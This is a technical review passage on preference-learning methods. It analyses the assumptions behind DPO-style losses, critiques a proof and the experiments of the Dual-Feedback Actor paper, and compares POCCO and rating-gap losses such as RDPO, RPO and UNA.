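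Length also biases the loss, because every extra token adds a negative term to the summed log-probability. If a policy gives each token a probability of 0.8, a response of 20 tokens has a log-probability of −4.5 and one of 60 tokens has −13.4. Without a reference policy and with β = 1, the policy predicts that annotators will prefer the shorter response 99.99% of the time. A reference policy removes most of this effect because its log-probabilities also fall with length. Length normalisation instead divides each sum by the number of tokens, which gives the two responses equal scores. But the derivation above applies to sums, and V(x) doesn't cancel when they are divided by different lengths. Suppose two responses have the same return and the optimal policy gives both a log-probability of −20. If one has 20 tokens and the other 40, their averages are −1 and −0.5, so the normalised formula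 predicts a 62% preference for the longer one when annotators would split evenly. Training on those even labels would make the longer response much less likely than the shorter one. Normalisation may still help when length bias is the larger problem, but the loss then no longer leads to the optimal policy for the returns.

Tools and conversations can also break the conditions. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that transitions stay deterministic when the model calls a tool that adds no randomness, such as a calculator. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) extends DPO to models that receive outside messages between their own turns, which adds a term to the derivation. This term is zero when the history fully determines each message, and the paper's loss is valid only in that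 case. The agents in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) receive feedback from their environment after every action. If that feedback varies by chance, as a customer's reply would, the extra term is no longer zero.

### What discounting and chance add

With a discount factor below 1, the plain sum of log-probabilities no longer telescopes. For deterministic transitions it becomes

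λ Σₜ log π*(aₜ|sₜ) = Σₜ rₜ − V(s₀) − (1 − γ) [ V(s₁) + V(s₂) + … ]

The rewards on the right are undiscounted, and the last term penalizes trajectories that spend a long time in high-value states. With γ = 0.99 and state values of about 50, each extra step subtracts about 0.5. Weighting each log-probability by γᵗ fixes this, because the values cancel again and the discounted return remains.

Random transitions are harder to deal with. The Q-value contains the average value of the next state, but the trajectory contains the state that actually came up. Even with the discount weights, a complete trajectory therefore satisfies

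λ Σₜ γᵗ log π*(aₜ|sₜ) = R(τ) − V(s₀) − luck

where luck = Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ ( V(sₜ₊₁) − E[ V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ ] ). *Skill or Luck?* (2024) illustrates the split with a lottery, where the player picks the numbers but the draw is chance. A policy's log-probabilities can reflect only the first, while the return includes both.

*In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same weighted sum to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Its gradient is still correct on average under random transitions because good and bad luck cancel out. With preference labels they don't cancel, because the return passes through the nonlinear logistic function before it reaches the learner.

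In Appendix B of their paper, Khorasani and colleagues claim a link between single-action and trajectory training that holds with discounting and random transitions. They define G(τ) as the discounted sum of each step's reward plus λ times the policy's entropy at that state, and assume that annotators compare trajectories by G. They conclude that the product of the optimal action probabilities along a trajectory is proportional to exp( (κ/β) G(τ) ), but their proof (equations 24 to 29) doesn't establish this.

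Equation 24 adds the entropy of the current state to the Q-value, although the value function in equation 23 already includes it. The example of the robot with two doors shows the effect even without chance or discounting. Both routes on the right pass through a state where the policy chooses evenly between two actions, so each has a G 0.69 higher than the route on the left. The claimed formula therefore gives the left route a probability of 20% and each right route 40%, but multiplying the optimal action probabilities along each route gives one-third.

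The next step rearranges equation 24 incorrectly. It drops the value of the current state, reverses the sign of the next state's value, and replaces the average over possible states with the state that came up. In equation 28, all the values then cancel and leave G, but V(s₀) and the luck term should remain. The left side of equation 28 also lacks the discount weights that G has. Equation 29 turns the result into a probability without normalising it. In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and κ = β = 1, this gives action A a "probability" of 17 instead of 0.665.

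The missing V(s₀) is harmless when every trajectory starts in the same state, because normalising the probabilities would restore it. The other errors change the answer. A corrected proof would need to assume deterministic transitions, no discounting, a common start state and labels that follow the plain return. The paper's GridWorld experiment reverses 40% of moves at random, so the proof can't explain the experiment's results.

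### A gamble that usually pays off

Suppose a robot can take a safe action that gives a reward of 0 or a risky one that gives +4 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. The risky action has an expected reward of −0.8. With λ = 1, the optimal policy takes the risky action with probability σ(−0.8) ≈ 0.31.

Now annotators with κ = 1 watch one trajectory of each kind and compare the returns. They prefer the risky one 98.2% of the time when it succeeded and 0.03% when it failed. Overall, they prefer it in 59% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.982 + 0.4 × 0.0003). With β = 1, the loss is lowest when the policy takes the risky action 59% of the time.

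Collecting more labels only brings the policy closer to taking the risk 59% of the time. Lowering β should make the policy choose the better action more reliably, but it makes the mistake worse. With β = 0.5, the policy takes the risk 67% of the time, while the optimal policy for that β takes it 17% of the time.

The error arises because the probability of a preference can't exceed 1. Annotators who already avoid a loss of 4 in 98.2% of comparisons can barely show that a loss of 8 is twice as bad, so the labels mostly reflect how often the gamble pays off. Less consistent annotators would reduce the error. With κ = 0.1 the logistic function is nearly a straight line over this range, and with β = 0.1 the policy takes the risk 34% of the time, close to the correct 31%. Comparisons between a winning gamble and a losing one don't help, because the policy took the same action in both and their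 log-probabilities are equal whatever it learns.

A trajectory theorem in the same appendix avoids the problem only by giving each trajectory its own probability. Applied to the gamble with κ = β, it gives a "policy" under which the robot takes the risk and wins 98% of the time. The robot can't win more than 60% of the time under any actual policy, because it chooses whether to gamble but not the outcome.

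A reward model that scores outcomes can get this right, because it can learn from the labels that the win, the loss and the safe result are worth 4, −8 and 0. Reinforcement learning then tries the risky action repeatedly and averages the scores of the resulting outcomes, which gives −0.8. A reward model that scores only the action, before the outcome is known, would make the same mistake as the policy.

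The reward model needs a lot of labels. The gamble would break even if the loss were 6. Annotators with κ = 1 would prefer a loss of 6 to the safe result about once in 400 comparisons, and a loss of 8 about once in 3,000, so telling these losses apart could take thousands of labels. Scalar rewards are far more efficient in this case, because about 200 numeric returns from the risky action would typically put its estimated mean two standard errors below zero.

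### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

The error also disappears if annotators judge the decision itself. A driving instructor marks down a pupil for overtaking on a blind bend even when nothing was coming. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, build their method on this idea, which they credit to earlier work by Knox and colleagues. The regret of an action is V(s) − Q(s, a), the amount of expected return it gives up compared with optimal behaviour. The advantage is the same quantity with the opposite sign. Under the regret model, annotators prefer the trajectory with the lower total regret:

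P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ( κ [ Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ) along τ₁ − Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ) along τ₂ ] ), where A = Q − V

At the entropy-regularised optimum, A is exactly λ log π*. Substituting λ log π* for A gives the trajectory loss with discount weights. This step needs no telescoping, so the result holds for random transitions, different starting states, and clips that stop before the task is over. In the gamble, annotators would compare −0.8 with 0 whatever the outcome. They would prefer the risky action 31% of the time, and the policy would learn to take it at the same rate.

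Hejna and colleagues give an example in which a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and no other reward. The robot doesn't reach the goal in either of two clips, but it moves towards the goal in the first and away from it in the second. Both clips have a return of 0, so an annotator who compares returns would have no preference between them. The regret model predicts a preference for the first clip, which most people would surely choose.

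The regret model assumes that annotators know a lot, though. To judge the gamble correctly, they have to know how often it succeeds, which they can't learn from watching a single successful attempt. They also need to know what the best policy would do afterwards. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes knowledge of the annotators' discount factor, which would be hard to communicate in practice. The two models may suit different kinds of feedback. For example, a user who picks the program that worked is probably judging the outcome.

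The experiments show that the loss works when the regret model is true, but they provide limited evidence on how people judge. In the main ones, Hejna and colleagues simulated the labels from regret, which they estimated with a policy that always succeeded at the task. With one label per clip, their method did better than earlier methods on five of six robot-arm tasks when the policy received the robot's state directly. From camera images, it did about as well on most tasks as a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, and it trained 1.6 times faster with less than a quarter of the parameters.

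Results with real human labels were mixed. On a dataset with 100 labels for a simulated hopping robot, the method scored 109 and the reward-model baseline scored 89. On another with 500 labels for a walking robot, the method scored 48 and the baseline scored 72. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the second set of labels may not follow the regret model, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. This is plausible, and if true it means that the method depends on how annotators choose their labels. Later papers have continued to use the regret model, including *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025).

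### One label for many steps

One label covers every step in a trajectory, whichever way annotators judge. The undiscounted loss pushes up the log-probabilities of all the winner's actions equally and pushes down those of all the loser's actions equally, even if a single mistake decided the comparison. Training can identify the mistake only from many comparisons, where the good actions around it also appear in winning trajectories. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

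*From r to Q\** includes an encouraging example. The researchers took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. A model trained with DPO on whole summaries gave the altered words low implicit rewards and barely changed its scores for the other words. This is only one example, and the paper calls for larger studies.

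Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite in robot control. A standard reward model trained on labelled clips gave nearly the same reward to every step within a clip, so they weighted the steps by their similarity to an expert demonstration. With 100 labels and one demonstration, a simulated robot arm trained with their method closed a box 47% of the time, compared with 2% for an arm trained with the standard reward model. On an easier task, pulling a lever, both methods succeeded about 98% of the time. The standard model had no demonstration to learn from, so part of the gain comes from the extra data.

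Another option is to ask for comparisons of individual steps. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, argue that existing methods for pairwise preferences are inefficient over long horizons. They define preferences between state-action pairs, and call a policy optimal if its typical pairs are, on average, at least as good as those of any other policy. They prove that, under standard conditions on the environment, a policy that uses only the current state can do as well as one that uses the whole history. The preferences can also be circular, which can arise when an annotator favours whichever robot does better on at least two of position, speed and stability.

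## Turning numeric rewards into preference labels

When numeric rewards are available, a program can compare individual steps without asking a person to judge them. Khorasani and colleagues' Dual-Feedback Actor (DFA) does this by using a critic to help label pairs of actions.

### From a reward to a label

DFA repeats five steps:

1. The policy acts, and the program saves each state, action and reward in a replay buffer, which is a memory of recent steps.
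2. The critic trains on the saved steps, as in soft actor-critic (SAC).
3. The program samples 256 states from the buffer. For each state s, it looks up the action a that the robot took there. It then finds the nearest other state in the buffer by straight-line distance, and borrows the action a′ that the robot took in that state.
4. The critic estimates Q(s, a) and Q(s, a′). The action with the higher estimate becomes the winner and the other becomes the loser.
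5. The policy takes one gradient step on the preference loss for these 256 labels, and the next gradient step uses a new batch.

The loss is the one from the single-state theorem. The published formula for synthetic labels leaves out β. This looks like a mistake because, according to the text, β scales the loss, and its listed settings range from 0.2 to 0.4.

Suppose a cart balancing a pole applies a force of 0.6 when the pole leans 3.0 degrees to the right. The closest match in the buffer is a lean of 3.1 degrees, where the cart applied a force of 0.2. The critic estimates the value of both forces at 3.0 degrees and gets 41.2 for 0.6 and 40.9 for 0.2. The label therefore ranks 0.6 above 0.2 at 3.0 degrees, and the policy becomes more likely to push hard at that angle.

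The program borrows an action because a robot almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so the buffer usually has only one action per state. The program could instead sample a second action from the current policy, which needs no search, but the critic may be less reliable on actions the robot has never tried in similar states.

### One loss with no rewards in it

A human label for a single step, like a synthetic label, consists of a state, a winning action and a losing action. DFA therefore has a single objective in the sense that it can train on both kinds of label with one loss. The loss contains no rewards or Q-values, so rewards influence the policy only by determining which of two actions wins.

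This avoids the problem of units because the developer never has to add a test score to a log-probability. Multiplying every Q-value by 100 would leave every label unchanged. In SAC, the same change would make the entropy bonus 100 times less important, because the Q-values appear in the policy's objective.

The developer must still balance rewards against human judgement, but the balance now depends on how many labels of each kind the policy trains on. Suppose a code assistant's tests favour program A, users favour program B, and the training data contain nine labels from the tests for every label from a user. These labels have the same effect as a soft label of 0.9, so with β = 0.5 the policy learns to write A 81 times as often as B. With equal numbers of labels from tests and users, it would write both equally often. The result is the same whether A passes one more test than B or nine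 more. Khorasani and colleagues give no rule for choosing the proportions.

### When a label update matches soft actor-critic

SAC alternates between improving the critic's estimates for the current policy and moving the policy towards the best one for those estimates. Khorasani and colleagues show in Remark 5.3 that preference labels can replace the second step if the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model with the critic's current estimates as the values. The single-state theorem then applies with those estimates in place of the optimal Q-values, and again λ = β/κ. The substitution works because the proof requires only that the labels follow some fixed set of values, which need not be optimal.

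Suppose an early critic in the running example estimates the values of A, B and C as 0, 1 and 0.5, when the true values are 2, 1 and 0. With κ = 1 and β = 0.5, minimising the loss gives a policy that takes A 9% of the time, B 67% and C 24%. The robot still tries A often enough for the critic to learn that A is better than B. As the estimates approach the true values, repeated updates lead to the policy that SAC would have learned.

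The remark assumes that the policy fully minimises the loss before the critic changes. DFA instead takes one gradient step per batch, but SAC also works in small steps, so the important difference between them is the labels.

### Hard labels discard the size of the gap

DFA always labels the action with the higher estimate as preferred, rather than sampling the label from a Bradley-Terry model, so a gap of 0.01 gives the same label as a gap of 10. If the policy considers the two actions equally likely and β = 0.5, the loss gradient with respect to the difference in their log-probabilities has magnitude 0.25 for either gap.

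A soft label would keep the magnitude at almost no cost, because the critic has already computed both estimates. The program would set

p = σ( κ [ Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) ] )

and train the policy on the loss −p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P), where P is the policy's predicted probability that a beats a′. With κ = 1, a gap of 10 still pushes with a strength of 0.25, but a gap of 0.01 now pushes with a strength of only 0.00125. Drawing the winner at random, so that a wins with probability p, would have the same effect on average.

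The table shows what soft labels recover in the running example, with κ = 1 and β = 0.5. All three sets of values have the order A, B, C, so they produce the same hard labels.

| Values of A, B and C | Hard label for A over B | Soft label for A over B | Policy from soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 100% | 73% | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |
| 2, 1.99, 0 | 100% | 50.2% | 0.500, 0.490, 0.009 |
| 2, −8, −9 | 100% | 99.995% | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 |

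With hard labels, training would push the policy towards always taking A in all three cases. Khorasani and colleagues claim that DFA inherits SAC's exploration, but the theorem supports this only for labels that sometimes disagree. Their settings include an entropy weight λ for DFA, but the preference loss has no entropy term, so as they describe the algorithm, λ can affect the policy only through the critic's estimates.

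The theorem also assumes a finite set of actions, but the same problem arises when robots choose from a continuous range. Suppose the value of a force falls with the square of its distance from the best force, and the policy is a bell curve centred on the best force. The winner is then always closer to the centre than the loser, so narrowing the curve always lowers the loss on hard labels. With soft labels, the loss is lowest when the curve's variance is β/(2κ), which gives a standard deviation of 0.22 for β = 0.2 and κ = 2.

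Soft labels would also help a developer who mixes in human judgements. In the code assistant example, suppose A's value exceeds B's by only 0.01, and the tests again supply nine labels for every user vote for B. Averaging the soft labels with the votes gives A a 45% chance of winning, so the policy would write B about 1.5 times as often as A. The users' votes would decide the near-tie, which is surely where they are most useful. With hard labels, the nine test labels for A would outweigh each user's vote for B.

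A developer who generates labels can choose κ, unlike one who collects them from people. Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Sign-SZPO*, call it "arguably restrictive" to assume a known formula for how human preferences depend on returns. With synthetic labels, the developer writes the formula and so doesn't have to assume it. Setting κ = β/λ would reproduce SAC's policy for any chosen λ.

The difference may be smaller in practice than in the table. With β = 0.2 and λ = 0.01, which Khorasani and colleagues use on three of their six tasks, κ would be 20. A gap of 0.25 would then give a soft label of 99.3%. Hard labels would therefore be close to correct for most pairs with a clear winner and badly wrong only for near-ties.

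Noise in the critic can also restore some of the information about magnitude. If random errors in the estimated gap had a standard deviation of 1 and were independent across batches, an action with a true advantage of 0.01 would win 50.4% of its labels, and one with an advantage of 2 would win 97.7%. But successive versions of a critic are nearly identical, so their errors persist for many batches. As the errors shrink, the labels become more consistent and the policy more deterministic.

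### Early errors and the nearest-state search

Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic labels inherit noise from early Q-value estimates. A new critic's labels always treat one action as certainly better, even though the critic has learned almost nothing about which action is better. SAC depends on the same critic, but small errors harm it less. Suppose action A is better than action B, but the critic rates B higher by 0.05. A soft label with κ = 1 would push the policy toward B with a strength of 0.006, while a hard label pushes it toward B 40 times as strongly.

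DFA can recover from wrong labels because each gradient step uses labels from the current critic. When the critic's estimates improve, the same pair of actions can get the opposite label, whereas human labels in the same dataset would stay fixed.

The choice of pairs may make the noise worse. Consecutive states in a robot's movement are often very similar, so the nearest state will often come from just before or after the sampled one. The two actions may then be similar too, with a small gap in value and a label that depends mostly on the critic's errors. A humanoid robot has many joint positions and velocities, so the nearest state may not be very near. Straight-line distance also gives the most weight to the measurements with the largest numbers, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter for choosing an action.

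The other limitation Khorasani and colleagues mention is the search, which compares each sampled state with every state in the buffer. With 256 sampled states and a buffer of 20,000, each gradient step requires about 5 million distance calculations. A buffer of one million would require 256 million.

### The control experiments

Khorasani and colleagues compared DFA with SAC on six simulated control tasks. Each algorithm ran for 10 million environment interactions with five random seeds. They used SAC as the only baseline on the grounds that published benchmarks consistently rank it as the strongest on many environments. Both algorithms used the same buffer and batch sizes, and the researchers tuned the remaining parameters separately for each task with a grid search.

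| Task | Goal | λ in SAC | λ in DFA | Result claimed in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | walk on two legs | 0.1 | 0.01 | DFA equal or better |
| Hopper | hop forward on one leg | 0.2 | 0.1 | DFA equal or better |
| Swimmer | propel a three-link body through fluid | 0.01 | 0.01 | DFA equal or better |
| Humanoid | walk quickly with 17 joints | 0.01 | 0.01 | DFA equal or better |
| MountainCarContinuous | build momentum to climb a hill | 0.1 | 0.01 | DFA learned, SAC didn't |
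| Inverted Pendulum | balance a pole on a cart | 0.2 | 0.01 | none |

The caption of the paper's graph extends the claim of equal or better performance to all six tasks. The paper reports the returns only in this graph, so readers can't calculate the size of any advantage precisely. The graph shows 90% confidence intervals, but with five runs, an interval calculated in the standard way extends almost one standard deviation on either side of the mean, so modest differences between the algorithms would be hard to detect.

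On MountainCarContinuous, where a car must get up a hill, Khorasani and colleagues couldn't find any settings that let SAC learn, and they note that others have reported the same problem. DFA learned a good policy with parameters from the same range they used on the other tasks. This favours DFA, but the paper doesn't explain why preference labels would help on this task.

The settings make SAC a weak baseline. Its networks had 64 hidden units, while Haarnoja and colleagues used 256 in each layer. The buffer held 20,000 steps, compared with a million in their experiments. With 32 copies of the environment running in parallel, that is 625 steps from each copy, or 0.2% of the whole run. A small buffer removes one of SAC's main strengths, the ability to keep learning from old experience. DFA had the same buffer limit but also benefits from it, because the nearest-state search is faster with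 fewer stored steps. The experiments can't show how the two would compare at SAC's usual settings.

DFA's learning curves were also noticeably smoother than SAC's. Khorasani and colleagues suggest that the synthetic labels act as a regulariser that removes noise. This is plausible, because a label changes only when an error in the critic reverses the order of two actions. But other causes could contribute to SAC's fluctuations. On four of the six tasks, SAC had a larger entropy weight than DFA, which makes its actions more random. The learning rate was 0.001, about three times the rate Haarnoja and colleagues used. Khorasani and colleagues report that SAC's average returns fell at lower learning rates. They didn't run DFA with soft labels or with a different way of choosing pairs, so it isn't clear which part of the algorithm produced the smoother curves.

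DFA took longer to run than SAC. Ten million interactions on Inverted Pendulum took DFA 8 hours on average and SAC 6.5 hours. On Swimmer, DFA took 9 hours and SAC took 8. Khorasani and colleagues argue that this matters little because DFA needs fewer steps on some tasks, including Swimmer and MountainCarContinuous.

They also conclude that the results confirm their theorem, and that a developer can drop numeric rewards without losing performance if the labels match the optimal Q-values. The experiments don't show either, because rewards trained the critic throughout every run and the labels came from its estimates instead of the optimal values. The labels were also hard, so they didn't follow the model that the theorem requires. The experiments do show that a policy can learn to walk and hop from rankings of action pairs, with no direct access to the critic's numbers.

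None of these runs used human labels, so they don't test a mixture of the two kinds of feedback. The paper's GridWorld experiment doesn't test a mixture either, because its policy learned from simulated comparisons of trajectories and received no rewards. Khorasani and colleagues posted the paper in August 2025, and there appears to be no revised version, conference publication or independent replication.

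### Labels from exact scores

Critic errors don't affect the labels when a program can calculate the score of a finished solution exactly. *Preference-Driven Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization with Conditional Computation* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses labels based on such scores for planning problems with conflicting goals. In one problem, a salesman has to visit every town once, and each route has two lengths because each town has two sets of coordinates. Reducing one length usually increases the other.

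Their method, POCCO, splits the problem into 101 subproblems, each of which gives different weights to the two lengths. For each subproblem, the policy builds several complete routes, one town at a time. The program adds up the weighted lengths of each route, and in every pair the route with the lower total wins. The loss for a pair is

−log σ( β [ log π(winner)/|winner| − log π(loser)/|loser| ] )

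where |winner| and |loser| are the numbers of steps in the two solutions. There is no reference policy. Every route through 100 towns has the same number of steps, so on this problem the division only rescales β. The chosen value of 3.5 is equivalent to 0.035 applied to the summed log-probability. In another of their problems, packing a knapsack, solutions contain different numbers of items, so the division also changes their relative scores.

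POCCO's labels are hard, so a route that is 1% shorter counts as much as one that is half the length. This matters less for routing than for a robot, because each subproblem has a definite best solution that the order of the scores is enough to identify, and the developer wants a policy that always produces it. Building a route also involves no chance, so a bad decision can't get a good score by luck. The main danger is that the policy settles on one route before it finds a better one.

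Fan and colleagues compared this loss with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that raises the log-probability of each solution in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline. WE-CA, an existing solver, performed about as well after 100 passes of training with preference labels as after 200 passes with REINFORCE.

POCCO also adds a new network component, which sends different subproblems through different parts of the network. A separate test makes it possible to distinguish the two changes. The table gives the percentage by which each solver's result exceeded that of LKH, a strong conventional solver, on problems with 100 towns:

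| Weighting of the two lengths | WE-CA with REINFORCE | WE-CA with preference labels | Full POCCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 0.64% | 0.44% | 0.25% |
| Equal | 1.10% | 0.89% | 0.79% |
| Only the second | 0.61% | 0.46% | 0.24% |

Switching from rewards to labels reduced excess length by 0.15 to 0.21 percentage points, which is 41% to 68% of POCCO's total improvement. The effect is consistent but small in absolute terms. Fan and colleagues report no error bars because repeated training would take too many resources. They test their main results for significance, but without repeated training it is hard to know how much the gains would vary between runs.

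They attribute the faster learning to steadier gradients. In the first batch of training on 100 towns, the variance of the gradient was 10.1 under REINFORCE and 0.00006 under preference learning. Most of this difference may be due to scale, because dividing the log-probability by 100 steps reduces the variance of its gradient by a factor of 10,000, regardless of the labels. The optimiser, Adam, also largely compensates for the overall size of the gradients. A fair comparison would divide the variance by the square of the average gradient.

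On most other tests, the full system did better than its rivals. The main measure was hypervolume, which rises as solutions improve on all goals and cover more of the trade-offs between them. With 200 towns, POCCO scored 0.737 and a version trained with DPO scored 0.733. The DPO version needed a reference policy, updated after every pass, and took 122 hours to train, compared with 36 for POCCO. On knapsack problems with 300 items, POCCO did slightly worse than WE-CA (0.595 versus 0.600), but with 1,000 items it did far better (0.841 versus 0.244). POCCO also includes the new network component in these comparisons, so preference labels may account for only part of its gains over WE-CA.

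Fan and colleagues tested labels that did not depend on the weights. Often one route is better on the first length and another on the second. When they treated such pairs as ties and excluded them from training, hypervolume on 100 towns fell from 0.706 to 0.560. They suggest that too few pairs were left to learn from, especially early in training, when many solutions are of similar quality.

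## Using rating gaps inside a preference loss

The Dual-Feedback Actor and POCCO both start from numbers and keep only their order. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two small examples of the information a language model can lose this way. In the first, the data are one pair of responses, scored 9 and 8 out of 10. The ideal DPO policy always gives the 9, although the 8 is nearly as good. In the second, responses scored 9 and 1 have each beaten a response scored 0. No label compares the two winners, so a policy that always gives the 1 fits the data as well as one that always gives the 9.

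One remedy is to put the scores in the prompt. Each pair then becomes two training examples. If the two responses scored 9 and 8, the first is preferred when the prompt asks for a score of 9, and the second is preferred when it asks for a score of 8. After training, the developer prompts the model for a response with a score of 10.

Other methods leave the prompt unchanged and put the rating gap into the loss. Most train offline, on a fixed dataset of prompts, responses, labels and ratings. Let g be a pair's rating gap and u its implicit reward gap, which is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The DPO loss is then −log σ(u). These methods use g as an offset to u, a target for u, part of a separate loss term, or a weight on the pair.

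### The gap as an offset

Viano and colleagues subtract the rating gap inside the logistic function. The loss of their method, Rating DPO or RDPO, is

L = −log σ( u − (β/β₁) g )

The developer sets β₁ according to how much they trust the ratings. A smaller β₁ reflects more trust and makes the offset larger. As β₁ approaches infinity, RDPO becomes DPO.

The derivation follows that of DPO, except that the rating r̂ joins the reward in the KL-regularised objective:

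maximise E[ r(x, y) + (β/β₁) r̂(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref exp( r/β + r̂/β₁ ). Solving for r and subtracting its values for two responses gives u − (β/β₁) g, where u is the implicit reward gap and g is the rating gap. The labels are therefore used to fit only the part of the implicit reward gap that the ratings don't account for.

Suppose many annotators compare responses a and b, and a is better by a true gap of 1, so 73% of them prefer it. Let u and g always be a's value minus b's, whichever response wins a particular comparison. The RDPO loss is lowest when u − (β/β₁) g = 1. With β₁ = β and an accurate rating gap of 1, this gives u = 2, while DPO would give u = 1, because the labels and the ratings contain the same information and RDPO counts it twice.

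The double counting has the same effect as a weaker KL penalty, so it is less harmful than it looks. When the ratings equal the true rewards, RDPO's policy is optimal for a penalty of ββ₁/(β + β₁), which is half of β when β₁ = β. In the running example, with values of 2, 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy and β = β₁ = 1, RDPO gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. DPO would reach the same policy with β = 0.5. Viano and colleagues use this weaker penalty to evaluate RDPO in their statistical guarantee. A developer who wants the original penalty can double both β and β₁.

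If the rating gap is 3 while the true gap is still 1, the loss is lowest at u = 4. A reward gap of 2 would produce the same policy at half the KL penalty, so RDPO in effect averages the true gap of 1 and the mistaken gap of 3.

These figures assume that annotators sometimes disagree. If a dataset has one label per pair, the RDPO loss keeps falling as u grows, just as the DPO loss does, so the offset sets no upper limit on u. The offset does change the strength of the updates. At the start of training, when u = 0, DPO pushes every pair apart with a strength of 0.5. With β₁ = β, RDPO's strength is 0.5 for a tie in the ratings, 0.73 for a gap of 1 and 0.95 for a gap of 3, and it falls below 0.5 only once u has passed the offset. If the annotator preferred the response with the lower rating, g is negative and the strength starts below 0.5.

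Viano and colleagues' guarantee covers only policies for which u − (β/β₁) g stays within fixed bounds, which the loss itself doesn't enforce. When they added a penalty for leaving the bounds, results improved slightly on two language models and got slightly worse on a third. Their variant RIPO deals with the problem more directly by replacing the logistic loss with a squared one:

L = ( u − (β/β₁) g − 1/2 )²

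When each pair has one label, this loss is lowest at exactly 0.5 above the offset, so it is IPO with a separate target for each pair.

Offsets are older than RDPO. DPO with an offset, which Amini and colleagues proposed in 2024, also requires a wider gap when one response is much better than the other. Meta used an offset with three possible sizes when training Llama 2, while RDPO allows any size.

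The size of an offset has a clear meaning only if judgements are equally reliable on every prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore learn a scale q for each prompt. Annotators say how strongly they prefer the winner, and the developer converts each answer into an offset m. The scale can then enter in two ways:

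- −log σ( u/q − m ), where the push weakens once u passes mq
- −log σ( (u − m)/q ), where the push weakens once u passes m, and q sets how sharply

With m = 2, raising q from 0.5 to 2 moves the threshold from 1 to 4 in the first version and leaves it at 2 in the second.

Most prompts have only one comparison, which is not enough to estimate a scale. The method therefore trains five pilot policies, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and measures u on the prompts each pilot hasn't seen. A small network then learns to predict q from the prompt, with q limited to between 0.5 and 2. The fitted scale may reflect unclear prompts or disagreement among annotators, but it may also reflect errors in the pilots.

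The most successful variant uses the second formula and divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length. When used to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it won 68.0% of comparisons against DPO on a set of 400 prompts and 65.3% on a set of 800, with a reward model as the judge. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to 805 instructions, it scored 21.6% after a correction for length, compared with 16.4% for DPO. Since the variant changes the offset, the scale and the treatment of length together, the offset may account for only part of the improvement.

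### The gap as a target

An offset tells the policy how far apart to push two responses at least. A target also tells it when to stop. Distilled DPO, which Fisch and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the squared error (u − g)², so the loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap equals the rating gap. NVIDIA's Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) generalises this. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, write the loss as

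L = D( u ‖ ηg )

where η converts rating points into units of implicit reward and D is a measure of distance. One choice of D is half the squared difference. The other first turns both gaps into probabilities and takes the KL divergence between them. Apart from a constant, that gives

L = −p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u), where p = σ(ηg)

The Dual-Feedback Actor could have used this soft-label loss with its critic. Here a rating or a reward model supplies the values, and η replaces κ. Sun and colleagues show that several known methods are special cases. DPO is the KL version with an infinite target for every pair, and IPO is the squared version with a target of 1/2.

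Both distances are minimized at u = ηg, but their gradients with respect to u differ in size. If the target is 8 and the policy has reached 5, the squared loss has a gradient of magnitude 3. The KL loss has one of only 0.006, because the policy predicts the preference with 99.3% probability and the target is 99.97%. With a target of 1 and u = 0, the magnitudes are 1 and 0.23. The widest gaps therefore dominate training under the squared loss, while closer ones matter more under the KL loss. The KL loss also limits the effect of any one pair in which a careless rater gives a 1 instead of a 9.

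The targets can require large changes in response probabilities. With β = 0.1 and η = 1, a rating gap of one point requires the ratio between the two responses' probabilities to rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If each response has 200 tokens, this averages to a change of about 2.5% in each token's probability.

RPO also works with more than two responses per prompt. If the policy generates the responses during training and the squared loss compares each one with the average of the others, the loss has the same gradient as REINFORCE leave-one-out, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for maximising reward. NVIDIA first used RPO offline, on its Nemotron-4 340B model. According to Viano and colleagues, this training followed a round of DPO and used 300,000 examples, with lenient standards for the preferred responses. Poor preferred responses did no apparent harm, since the training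 data included their low ratings.

When the rating gap is the target for u, the preference labels have no effect on training. If the rating gap is 3 and the true gap is 1, training leads to u = 3, no matter how many annotators have compared the two responses.

### Scores for single responses

A rating gap of 1 can separate a 9 from an 8 or a 2 from a 1. All the losses above treat these pairs alike, a limitation that Viano and colleagues acknowledge. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *UNA*, fit the implicit reward of each response to its own score instead:

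L = ( β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − r(x, y) )²

UNA can train on a single scored response, which suits a code assistant whose tests score one program at a time. It can also treat a thumbs-up as a score of 1 and a thumbs-down as a score of 0, after scaling the implicit reward to between 0 and 1. For pairwise labels, it uses the DPO loss.

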